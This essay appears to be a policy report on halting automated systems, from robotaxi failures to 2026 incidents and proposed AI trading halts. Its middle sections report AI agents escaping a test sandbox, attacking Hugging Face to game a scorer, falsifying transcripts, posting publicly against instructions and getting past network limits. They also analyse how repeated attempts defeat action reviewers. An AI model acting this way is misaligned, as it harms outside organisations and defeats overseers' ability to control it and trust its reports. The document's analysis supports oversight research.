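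Urgency also makes take-over times hard to interpret. Drivers respond faster when a crash is close, but this may be only because they use spare time when they have it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found shorter times in heavier traffic and links alerts with a reduction of about 65 per cent in take-over time. A faster response does not show that a driver understood more, and it is weak evidence that the driver chose the right gap between other cars.

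*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) comes closer to measuring the quality of a takeover. Its models, based on 753 simulated handovers, accurately predicted the likelihood of a crash in 729 more from other experiments. The time available, traffic density and previous practice affected performance most, while drivers' other tasks explained little of it. This partly conflicts with the meta-analysis, in which handheld and visual tasks made a clear difference, but the meta-analysis measured only takeover time.

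Most drivers on a real motorway will get their first request to take control after months without one, and unlike people in a laboratory experiment, they won't be expecting it. Because practice made people faster in the experiments, results from people who have just had several handovers probably understate how hard the first one is. BEA made the same criticism of pilots' simulator sessions.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

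A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its fallback is to stop and contact remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights across a third of the city, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a person a request to confirm that it may proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of a power cut, but that the outage caused a surge in these requests. Staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. The 7,000 figure counts only successful crossings, so it does not show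 how many cars got stuck or for how long.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Police and fire crews directed traffic at major junctions, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home. Some of the taxis blocked others. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if their software treats each car as a separate case.

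Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. This was a sensible way to clear the streets, but people had to order it after the queue had formed. The cars had no automatic trigger for a citywide problem.

A queue of requests to remote staff can appear without warning. For example, if 500 cars share 20 remote staff and each request takes one minute to answer, the staff can handle 20 requests a minute.

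| Driving time between one car's requests | Cars standing still | Wait before staff respond |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours (an ordinary day) | One or two | Practically none |
| 20 minutes | 100 | Four minutes |
| Ten minutes | 300 | 14 minutes |

On an ordinary day, the staff could handle 12 times as many requests as they receive, but that margin disappears when the power fails. Cutting the driving time between requests from 20 minutes to ten triples the number of stationary cars. The problem could be worse on real streets, because a stopped car can block others and lead to more requests for help.

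Waymo said that it had designed the confirmation process in its early days and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. It also began an update that alerts cars to widespread power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively". The cars should then send fewer requests, which should shorten the queue. Whether this is safer depends on how often staff caught mistakes when they handled those requests, because they will now have fewer chances to correct them.

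### The car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a driverless car run by General Motors' company Cruise harmed a woman by moving again after it had stopped. Another car had struck her and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side-on collision. The car then pulled over automatically, dragging her 20 feet (six metres) beneath it (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

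Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense because it clears the road. A Cruise robotaxi tried to do this after hitting a pedestrian, and dragged her 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and made an error about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Staying where it first stopped would have been safer, and a person who could see the scene would have kept the car there.

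In the two San Francisco cases, Cruise's car should have stayed where it was and asked for help, while many of Waymo's needed to clear the junction. A rule that always stops the car or always pulls it over will fail in one of these situations. It seems reasonable to require a person's approval before a car moves at all after a collision with an unknown object, but at a dark traffic light, waiting for that approval can leave the car blocking the junction.

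California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The state said, among other things, that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash, and Cruise acknowledged this. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and it cut its workforce by 24 per cent, according to Koopman's (2024) analysis of the outside investigations Cruise had commissioned.

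### Many handovers to a small staff

When a lane-keeping system gives back control, each car has its own driver to take over. A snowstorm might make 10,000 cars hand back control at once, but none would have to wait for a person. The drivers' attention and skill would vary. A driverless taxi company saves money by having a few people serve many cars, so when the cars all need help in the same hour, some have to wait.

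The requests bunch together because they have a common cause, just as data centres disconnect together after the same dip in voltage. If the 500 cars in the example asked for help independently, on average fewer than two would need it at any moment, and the chance of more than 20 needing it at once would be almost zero. A planner relying on years of ordinary records would therefore conclude that 20 staff were plenty, but it would take about 46 to avoid a queue in the worst case in the table.

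More staff would help, but remote workers would be less prepared than a driver or pilot, because they see a new street with every request and haven't followed the car's journey. Bainbridge's operators wanted at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for a single plant. During a power cut, remote staff would have about a minute for each junction while other cars waited, which would encourage the quick approvals that make a confirmation step useless.

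When many cars have the same problem, it would make more sense to ask a supervisor one question about the whole area. The supervisor could decide that all cars should treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, avoid certain streets or park. That decision might take ten minutes, but it would replace hundreds of separate ones. A mistake would affect the entire fleet, though, so the cars would still need to be able to stop for dangers the supervisor couldn't see.

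Autonomous vehicle specialists Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman called the power cut "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a problem. A useful requirement would be a drill in which a large part of the fleet requests help at once and the regulator records how long the last car waits and whether it is blocking the road.

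## AI agents that had to be stopped in 2026

A single power cut left Waymo's cars all needing help at once, but most of them stopped and waited for it. It would be harder to handle many AI systems that fail together, keep acting, and do work that society cannot easily do without. Companies had to stop AI agents several times in 2026, and these incidents provide some evidence about such a failure. Hardly anyone depended on these agents, yet stopping some of them took days or weeks.

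### Christiano's hard case

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the harder case in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence, and they would score well too, because good behaviour earns them more work and trust. Meanwhile, society relies on automated systems for more and more tasks. Eventually it could no longer recover if many of these systems failed together, and those seeking influence would then have less reason to behave well.

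Christiano expects such a breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, the shock makes a few automated systems fail, which makes the shock worse. Other systems then fail because they face conditions unlike those in their training, and frightened people add to the failures. Afterwards, people might be unable to get rid of the systems that caused the trouble.

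This argument combines claims about shared causes, dependence and resistance, any of which could be true without the others. A shared cause can make systems act together without any bad intentions. Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid together because the same voltage dips reached all of them. Agents that run on copies of one model are far more alike than data centres are.

Stopping AI agents costs more when people depend on them. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand, which would also make it harder to judge when to stop them. If stopping costs C and would prevent a loss of H, it is worth stopping once the probability of a real fault exceeds C/H. If H is $10 million and stopping a test that nobody relies on costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.5 per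 cent. If the same agents manage a hospital's appointments and stopping them costs $4 million, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and by the time managers are that sure, much of the harm may have happened.

The most disputed claim is that some systems would resist attempts to remove them. Some models have interfered with a stop command in tests, but that is very different from many systems doing so together. In the comments on the essay, Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared them to the world's leaders, who could do irreparable damage if they all launched coups at once but are unlikely to do so without a strong way to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that systems might gain more from a crisis than from obeying the rules, especially if they expected people to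 take their influence back. He pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power around the same time without any binding agreement.

Christiano's median expectation was that people would avoid a catastrophe. But he thought they might not respond to the danger without a clear warning, and that if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized failure.

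### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board that OpenAI never meant them to have, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool its automatic scorer. The agents seem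 to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The timeline below comes mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The times of the first and last actions in the attack come from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet and make their first confirmed change to an outside site. Around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
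| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | An internal service fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI discovers that agents have compromised it and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face traced |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
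| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face traced |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. The agents' activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why those runs ended. The agents took their last action after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

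Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of AI software that sorts security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, all before it knew whose agents they were. This stopped the attack only within Hugging Face's own network, and ExploitGym runs continued at OpenAI for another six days.

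The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

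### Slow to notice, slow to decide

The earliest delays came from decisions, because by 27 June OpenAI's monitoring had already detected the agents, and responders had traced the alert to the right test and found the message board. They could have stopped the run, which no customer relied on, two weeks before agents took anything from Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

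The C/H rule suggests that even a weak suspicion should have been enough to justify a pause on 27 June. The staff probably misjudged H more than C. An alert from a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working, and the staff had an explanation that made this one seem ordinary. Knight Capital's staff had also failed to recognize what early warnings meant.

The agents' activity overwhelmed the service on 4 July, causing the first real interruption. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within about two days. But the people who approved the restart had not understood what had gone wrong, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board, although responders had come across it a week earlier. The agents were back on the internet within roughly a day of the restart.

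From 8 July, the delay was mostly in detecting the problem. Eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the next alert listed in OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when its staff used coding agents, and much less during research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system after the event, and the alert of 27 June did not lead to a stop.

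On 19 July the responders took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop the first run. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine outside their test environment and created an administrator account. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs.

Stopping everything took longer still. Responders deleted the administrator account early the next morning. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack had shut down, but on 29 July, ten days after the first stop, it found and stopped one more version.

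People also could not have understood the attack in the time available without help. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions. At two a minute, one person would need about 147 hours to read them, or nearly four working weeks. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log and says that this took hours instead of days.

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. The company set the scope of the outside investigation, which did not cover its response to the attack. It could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their work. OpenAI's account of what happened on 27 June is still credible, because the company had good reason to leave it out.

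### How close this came to the hard case

The attack supports the claim about shared causes fairly well. Most of the agents involved ran on the same research model, many had broken tasks, and all of them could reach the same internal service. But even near-identical systems did not all fail together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board.

OpenAI could end the tests without affecting customers, so dependence on the agents was almost no obstacle to stopping them. That makes the slow response more worrying, because stopping agents that run a hospital or a payment network would be a much harder decision. But a company would probably watch agents more closely if customers relied on them, and OpenAI did have stronger safeguards on its public products than on these tests.

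There is only weak evidence that agents resist being stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. The agents did this to mislead the scorer, which they wrongly expected to check their methods, and not to avoid being switched off. But people also use transcripts to decide whether to stop an agent, so a falsified transcript could delay a stop even if the agent falsified it for another reason.

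Models from Anthropic, another large AI company, broke into three real organisations during wrongly configured cybersecurity tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least three months after the first of those tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

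### What OpenAI paused, and on what condition

OpenAI had paused one model before the Hugging Face attack came to light. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also posted them on a public website for a contest in training small language models. OpenAI soon closed the post. Pausing the model could not undo the publication, because other contestants had already read the post, and six later record entries cite it.

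OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor. It then restored access for a limited group. To test the monitor, the company replayed a small number of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI gave no error rates and a replayed session does not always go wrong in the same way.

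OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in the attack had none of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. A company's automatic pause can only stop agents run by the teams that use it.

OpenAI later decided on its own to make several more pauses, including some in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

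| What OpenAI paused | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The ExploitGym test | From 20 July, with no restart announced in the August report | None published |
| The research model behind most of the attack | All training and use from 25 July | Approval for each piece of work, with restrictions and monitoring |
| Research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | From just after the incident; partly restored by 18 August | Each piece of work must meet new security rules |
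| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller trials and stronger evidence that the model behaves as intended |

The last three rows draw on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the restart date comes from *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Clearing the work piece by piece is a sensible way to restart because one mistaken approval then releases only one experiment, whereas the restart of 7 July released a whole class of tests.

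The August pauses had two causes: the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit serious security flaws by itself. OpenAI's written policy classed that ability level as "Critical" and committed the company to pausing development if a model reached it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Fortune describes the pauses as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

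The policy resembles a trigger in that it sets a limit for a measured ability, but the company that does the measuring is also the one that a pause would hurt. In this case OpenAI acted early, slowing work on Astra on 7 August, when it only suspected that the model had reached the limit. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the government did not order the delay and that OpenAI only informed it. A company can also withdraw or weaken such a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause the training of models it could not control.

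On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September the company had paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites over the summer. The two reports may be describing different parts of the same decision. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't check that confidence as easily as a 15-minute timer, and rivals' progress puts pressure on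 the company to decide soon that its safeguards are sufficient.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an agent's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Under the new system, simple detectors check every token, or small piece of text, that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking something up. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which starts their 30-minute limit.

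On 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule would instead require proof that it was safe to continue. The alert was real, so under that rule a full investigation should have led to a pause, but only if the staff recognised that the activity was outside what the test allowed.

On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. On 11 July, 26 minutes after first obtaining confidential data, agents shared the first credentials they had stolen from Hugging Face. An alert sent at the moment of the breach, followed by a half-hour discussion, would have been too late to prevent that, but it would still have come about 11 hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

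Reactor operators also get 30 minutes, but only after the reactor has shut down. OpenAI's agents may keep working for the full 30 minutes unless someone stops them sooner. It would be safer to pause the agents first and then use the 30 minutes to decide whether to restart them. False alarms would be more disruptive, but a paused test is usually in a safe state, so the disruption seems worth accepting for tests of hacking ability. OpenAI is working on a partial version in which the system would end a test if the people it pages do not respond quickly, which would make the rule a true automatic pause.

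Two levels of detection keep the number of times people are paged manageable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agents produce 100,000 harmless sequences of actions and ten harmful ones. The simple detectors catch 95 per cent of the harmful sequences but also flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The investigators then review the flagged sequences, confirming 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

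| Method | Harmful sequences caught | False alarms | Staff time at 30 minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors only | 9 or 10 of 10 | 5,000 | About 2,500 hours |
| Simple detectors, then investigators | 9 of 10 | 50 | About 30 hours |

The second level removes 99 per cent of the false alarms but slightly reduces detection. Both levels have to work, unlike a reactor's voting channels, so each one adds some missed faults. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between tasks. A smaller company might struggle to afford that.

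### Stops inside a coding agent

Agent products also have stops that apply to a single session. The monitor on OpenAI's long-running model checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something the user would not have approved. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review the record and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

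Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode that checks individual actions:

1. The agent asks to do something that needs extra permissions.
2. A second model reviews the request before anything happens.
3. If the action looks risky, the reviewer either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it.

In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested session of the attack. That may not be enough if an agent keeps trying. If a reviewer blocks 80 per cent of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that makes ten attempts gets at least one through 89 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

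A coding agent can therefore also count its blocked actions, and halt and ask a person once there have been too many. Suppose the same reviewer wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, and a harmless session contains 50 actions that need review:

| The session halts after | Chance that a dangerous action gets through first | Harmless sessions halted |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 20% | 39% |
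| Three blocks | 49% | 1.4% |
| No limit, ten attempts | 89% | None |

Halting after three blocks nearly halves the risk compared with having no limit, and interrupts only about one harmless session in 70. The true risk is probably higher than the table's figures, because an agent can learn from each refusal and change its next attempt. For an action that could do serious damage, it seems better to halt after the first block and accept the interruptions.

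Automatic refusals can also block legitimate requests in an emergency. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack, it sent the attackers' commands to leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. In a crisis like Christiano's, the people trying to stop the faulty systems would also depend on AI to understand them.

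### Approval by habit

Most of these stops end with a question to a person, so they can fail through approval fatigue, when people get so many requests that they approve them without reading carefully. Suppose a programmer reads ten requests a day carefully and approves the rest by habit. If the agent sends 100 requests in a day and one is dangerous, the programmer has a 10 per cent chance of reading that one carefully. If a reviewing model passes on only the ten that look riskiest, and includes the dangerous one 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Asking less often can therefore be safer, even when the reviewing model makes mistakes.

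When the monitor pauses a long-running session, the user decides whether to continue, but the user wants the work finished and may have waited hours for it. A limit like OSHA's on resetting a tripped breaker would suit coding agents. The user could dismiss the first pause in a session, but somebody with no stake in the result would decide on the second. Large companies could staff these reviews on an ordinary day, but if a fault in a widely used model paused thousands of sessions in the same hour, the reviewers would face a backlog like that of Waymo's remote staff.

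## Proposed halts for markets in which AI agents trade

A trading firm can switch off its own agents when they misbehave, but it may not notice a problem it shares with its rivals. If agents at 40 firms run on the same AI model and all sell in the same minute, each firm sees only its own sale, which looks sensible. Existing market halts trigger only after prices have moved a long way. Since June 2026 the Bank of England has been asking whether markets need another safeguard for this case, although very few firms let agents trade by themselves.

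### Breeden's speech and the "kill switch" headlines

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She described experiments with simulated markets that should show what makes AI agents herd, or trade in the same direction at the same time. She said this work could also explore remedies, including such guardrails and building public policy aims into agents' goals. She did not say that markets need the guardrails, and she gave no trigger, length or restart procedure.

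Some coverage made this sound more definite than Breeden had. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* opens by saying the Bank is "exploring the use of kill switches", though it reports her more cautious wording further down. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), says the Bank is researching kill switches and calling for updated global regulations. Breeden had said only that regulators must keep asking whether their existing rules are sufficient, and that more sophisticated governance may be necessary.

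Breeden doubted that firms could realistically have a person check everything their agents do. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, Hong Kong's securities regulator similarly wants controls that match an agent's powers and likely impact, and does not ask people to approve every action.

The Bank and other British authorities have since taken several smaller steps, none of which is a rule for halting agents. In October the Treasury asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, to consider the risks from AI agents (Legal 500, *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Two weeks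 later the committee called for safeguards that develop as firms give agents more authority.

### How much trading agents do now

The best figures come from a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

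The sources all indicate that trading by AI agents is rarer still. Fewer than 10 per cent of firms expected agents to carry out high-impact actions such as executing trades, even when they included their plans, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The Financial Times found that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all keep trading decisions with people, as relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The survey data are self-reported, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the whole sector.

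Herding can also occur when people place all the orders. If 40 fund managers ask the same model for advice and follow it, their orders will look alike. A halt that looked only for orders sent by agents would miss this, and most firms now use agents for advice. In an earlier survey reported in *Engaging with the machine* (Breeden, 2024), 11 per cent of firms used some form of AI in algorithmic trading.

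### Why similar models could sell together

Agents can herd even when none of them is faulty. In an invented example, 100 funds each have a 5 per cent chance of selling in a given hour, so on average five sell. If they decide independently, more than ten will rarely sell in the same hour. If 40 of them use the same model and always decide alike, all 40 will sell together in one hour out of 20, on average.

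Agents on the same model will usually differ somewhat, because firms give them different instructions and data. The usual measure of how alike they are is the correlation ρ between any two funds' decisions, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. With n funds that each sell with probability p, the number of sellers has the variance

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

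and its square root, the standard deviation, shows how far the number typically strays from five:

| Correlation between funds | Average number of sellers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |

Even a weak correlation more than triples the swings in selling. A risk manager at one fund couldn't detect the change, because that fund sells in 5 per cent of hours in every row.

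In her 2024 speech Breeden described how such selling could cause more selling. If the funds have borrowed to buy the same assets, a fall in price forces some of them to sell, which lowers the price further and forces others to sell too. She also listed dangers that don't depend on a shared model. A trading model whose goal is profit might learn to amplify a shock, exploit weaknesses in other firms' algorithms or collude with another model.

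Firms rely on a small group of AI suppliers. The three largest model providers accounted for 54 per cent of the model-provider relationships that firms reported in the 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin. That figure covers everything from coding to customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading. Only 24 per cent of firms claimed to know their outside suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A faulty software update could therefore make several firms miscalculate their risks on the same day, and none would be well placed to find out why.

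### Testing for herding in simulated markets

The experiments that Breeden mentioned belong to Project Logos, which the BIS Innovation Hub launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which AI agents built on large language models will act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions, and look for what strengthens or weakens the correlation between their decisions. BIS also plans to examine what happens under stress and to try interventions that change the agents' behaviour. It announced no number of agents and no results at the launch, and in November the Bank of England was still describing Logos as work in progress, so the project does not yet provide evidence about herding.

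Other simulations suggest that agents can come to act alike in more than one way. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* models a market of virtual investors that have their own beliefs, desires and intentions and also receive social signals. In such a market, agents running on different models could still converge by passing on the same rumour. 凤凰网 reports that AI programs trading with one another in a Wharton School simulation could gradually arrive at manipulated prices by responding to each other's moves, without communicating. If that happens in real markets, a halt aimed at one shared model would not stop it.

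Researchers can repeat a crash in a simulated market. They can run the same bad news 1,000 times with every agent on one model, then 1,000 times with the agents spread over five models, and see how much the correlation falls. They can also add a 15-minute halt to half of the runs. The halts of March 2020 can't be rerun, so researchers have only four cases and one near miss to study.

But the results depend on the designer's assumptions about how far each sale moves the simulated price, and a market with few patient buyers will crash easily whatever the agents do. Real firms keep their instructions and data secret, so researchers have to guess how different the agents will be, and that difference determines ρ. A language model may also recognise a copy of a past crash that it read about in training. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Finally,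 Logos concerns how managers divide money between assets, so it may be useful for studying a fall in prices over an afternoon but of very little use for studying a flash crash that lasts seconds.

Simulations can therefore show which designs are more likely to lead to herding and rule out a halt that fails even under favorable assumptions, but they can't determine where a regulator should set the limit.

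### A trigger based on shared behaviour

A price limit halts trading only after prices have moved too far, whatever the cause. A halt designed for AI agents could take effect earlier, when the agents start to act alike. Breeden did not propose such a trigger, so the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose 20 agents each trade a stock once a minute, and trading pauses when at least 16 of them are on the same side. If the agents bought and sold at random, they would trigger a false pause in about 1.2 per cent of minutes, or four or five times per stock in a US trading day. With 100 agents and the same 80 per cent threshold, random trading would almost never trigger one.

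News is harder to deal with, because when a company announces a disastrous loss, all its shareholders have a reason to sell, and agents that agree with one another are right. The trigger could compare agents with other traders. If 90 per cent of agents and 85 per cent of other traders are selling, they are probably reacting to the same news, whereas a shared mistake among the agents is more likely if other traders are evenly split. But agents read faster than people, so for the first minute or two after any announcement, a correct reaction by agents would look the same as a shared mistake. Waiting for people to catch up would prevent most of these false trips, but the trigger would lose most of the speed that was the reason for having it.

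The trigger would also miss danger that builds slowly. Agents could buy the same shares over six months without ever trading in one direction in the same minute, and then all need to sell on the same day.

Evasion would be easy at first. A firm could delay its agents' orders by random amounts or split them among several accounts, and an agent that knew the limit might do this without being told to. An agent might also sell early to avoid being caught in the pause. This is known as the magnet effect, and with AI agents it would happen at machine speed.

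### Stopping one model at every firm

Firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union must already be able to cancel all their orders at once, but that stops only one firm. A halt could instead stop one AI model at every firm that uses it. This would require knowing which trades the model made, and only the firm using it has that information. The model's provider can tell when the model is in use but may not know that it is trading, and the exchange can see the trade but not which model made it.

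Each order could carry a code identifying the model that generated it, which would help investigators even if nobody used the codes for a halt. The FCA has said it will work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, according to Legal 500. The Financial Policy Committee wants firms to be able to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

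Halts that apply only to AI orders would also require a decision about which orders count. One model may summarise the news, a second may choose the trades and a conventional program may send the orders. If only the sender counts, the firm has no AI orders. If any use of AI counts, nearly all orders might soon carry an AI code, and the halt would in effect cover the whole market. A firm could also avoid the halt by having a clerk approve each order with a click. The rule would have to cover whoever or whatever chose the trade, and regulators would have to check firms' records afterwards.

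A provider could cut off its model without any codes, but this would stop fraud checks and customer service along with trading. It also would not affect models that firms have downloaded and run on their own machines. Blocking orders at the exchange would stop only trading, and it would work whether the provider or the firm runs the model.

British regulators may lack the power to impose a halt aimed at a provider. The Treasury can bring outside suppliers under direct supervision if many financial firms depend on them, but Breeden pointed out in 2024 that this regime deals with suppliers that fail or suffer disruption. It does not address a model that works without interruption but gives everyone the same bad advice. She thought some requirements on model providers themselves might eventually be necessary.

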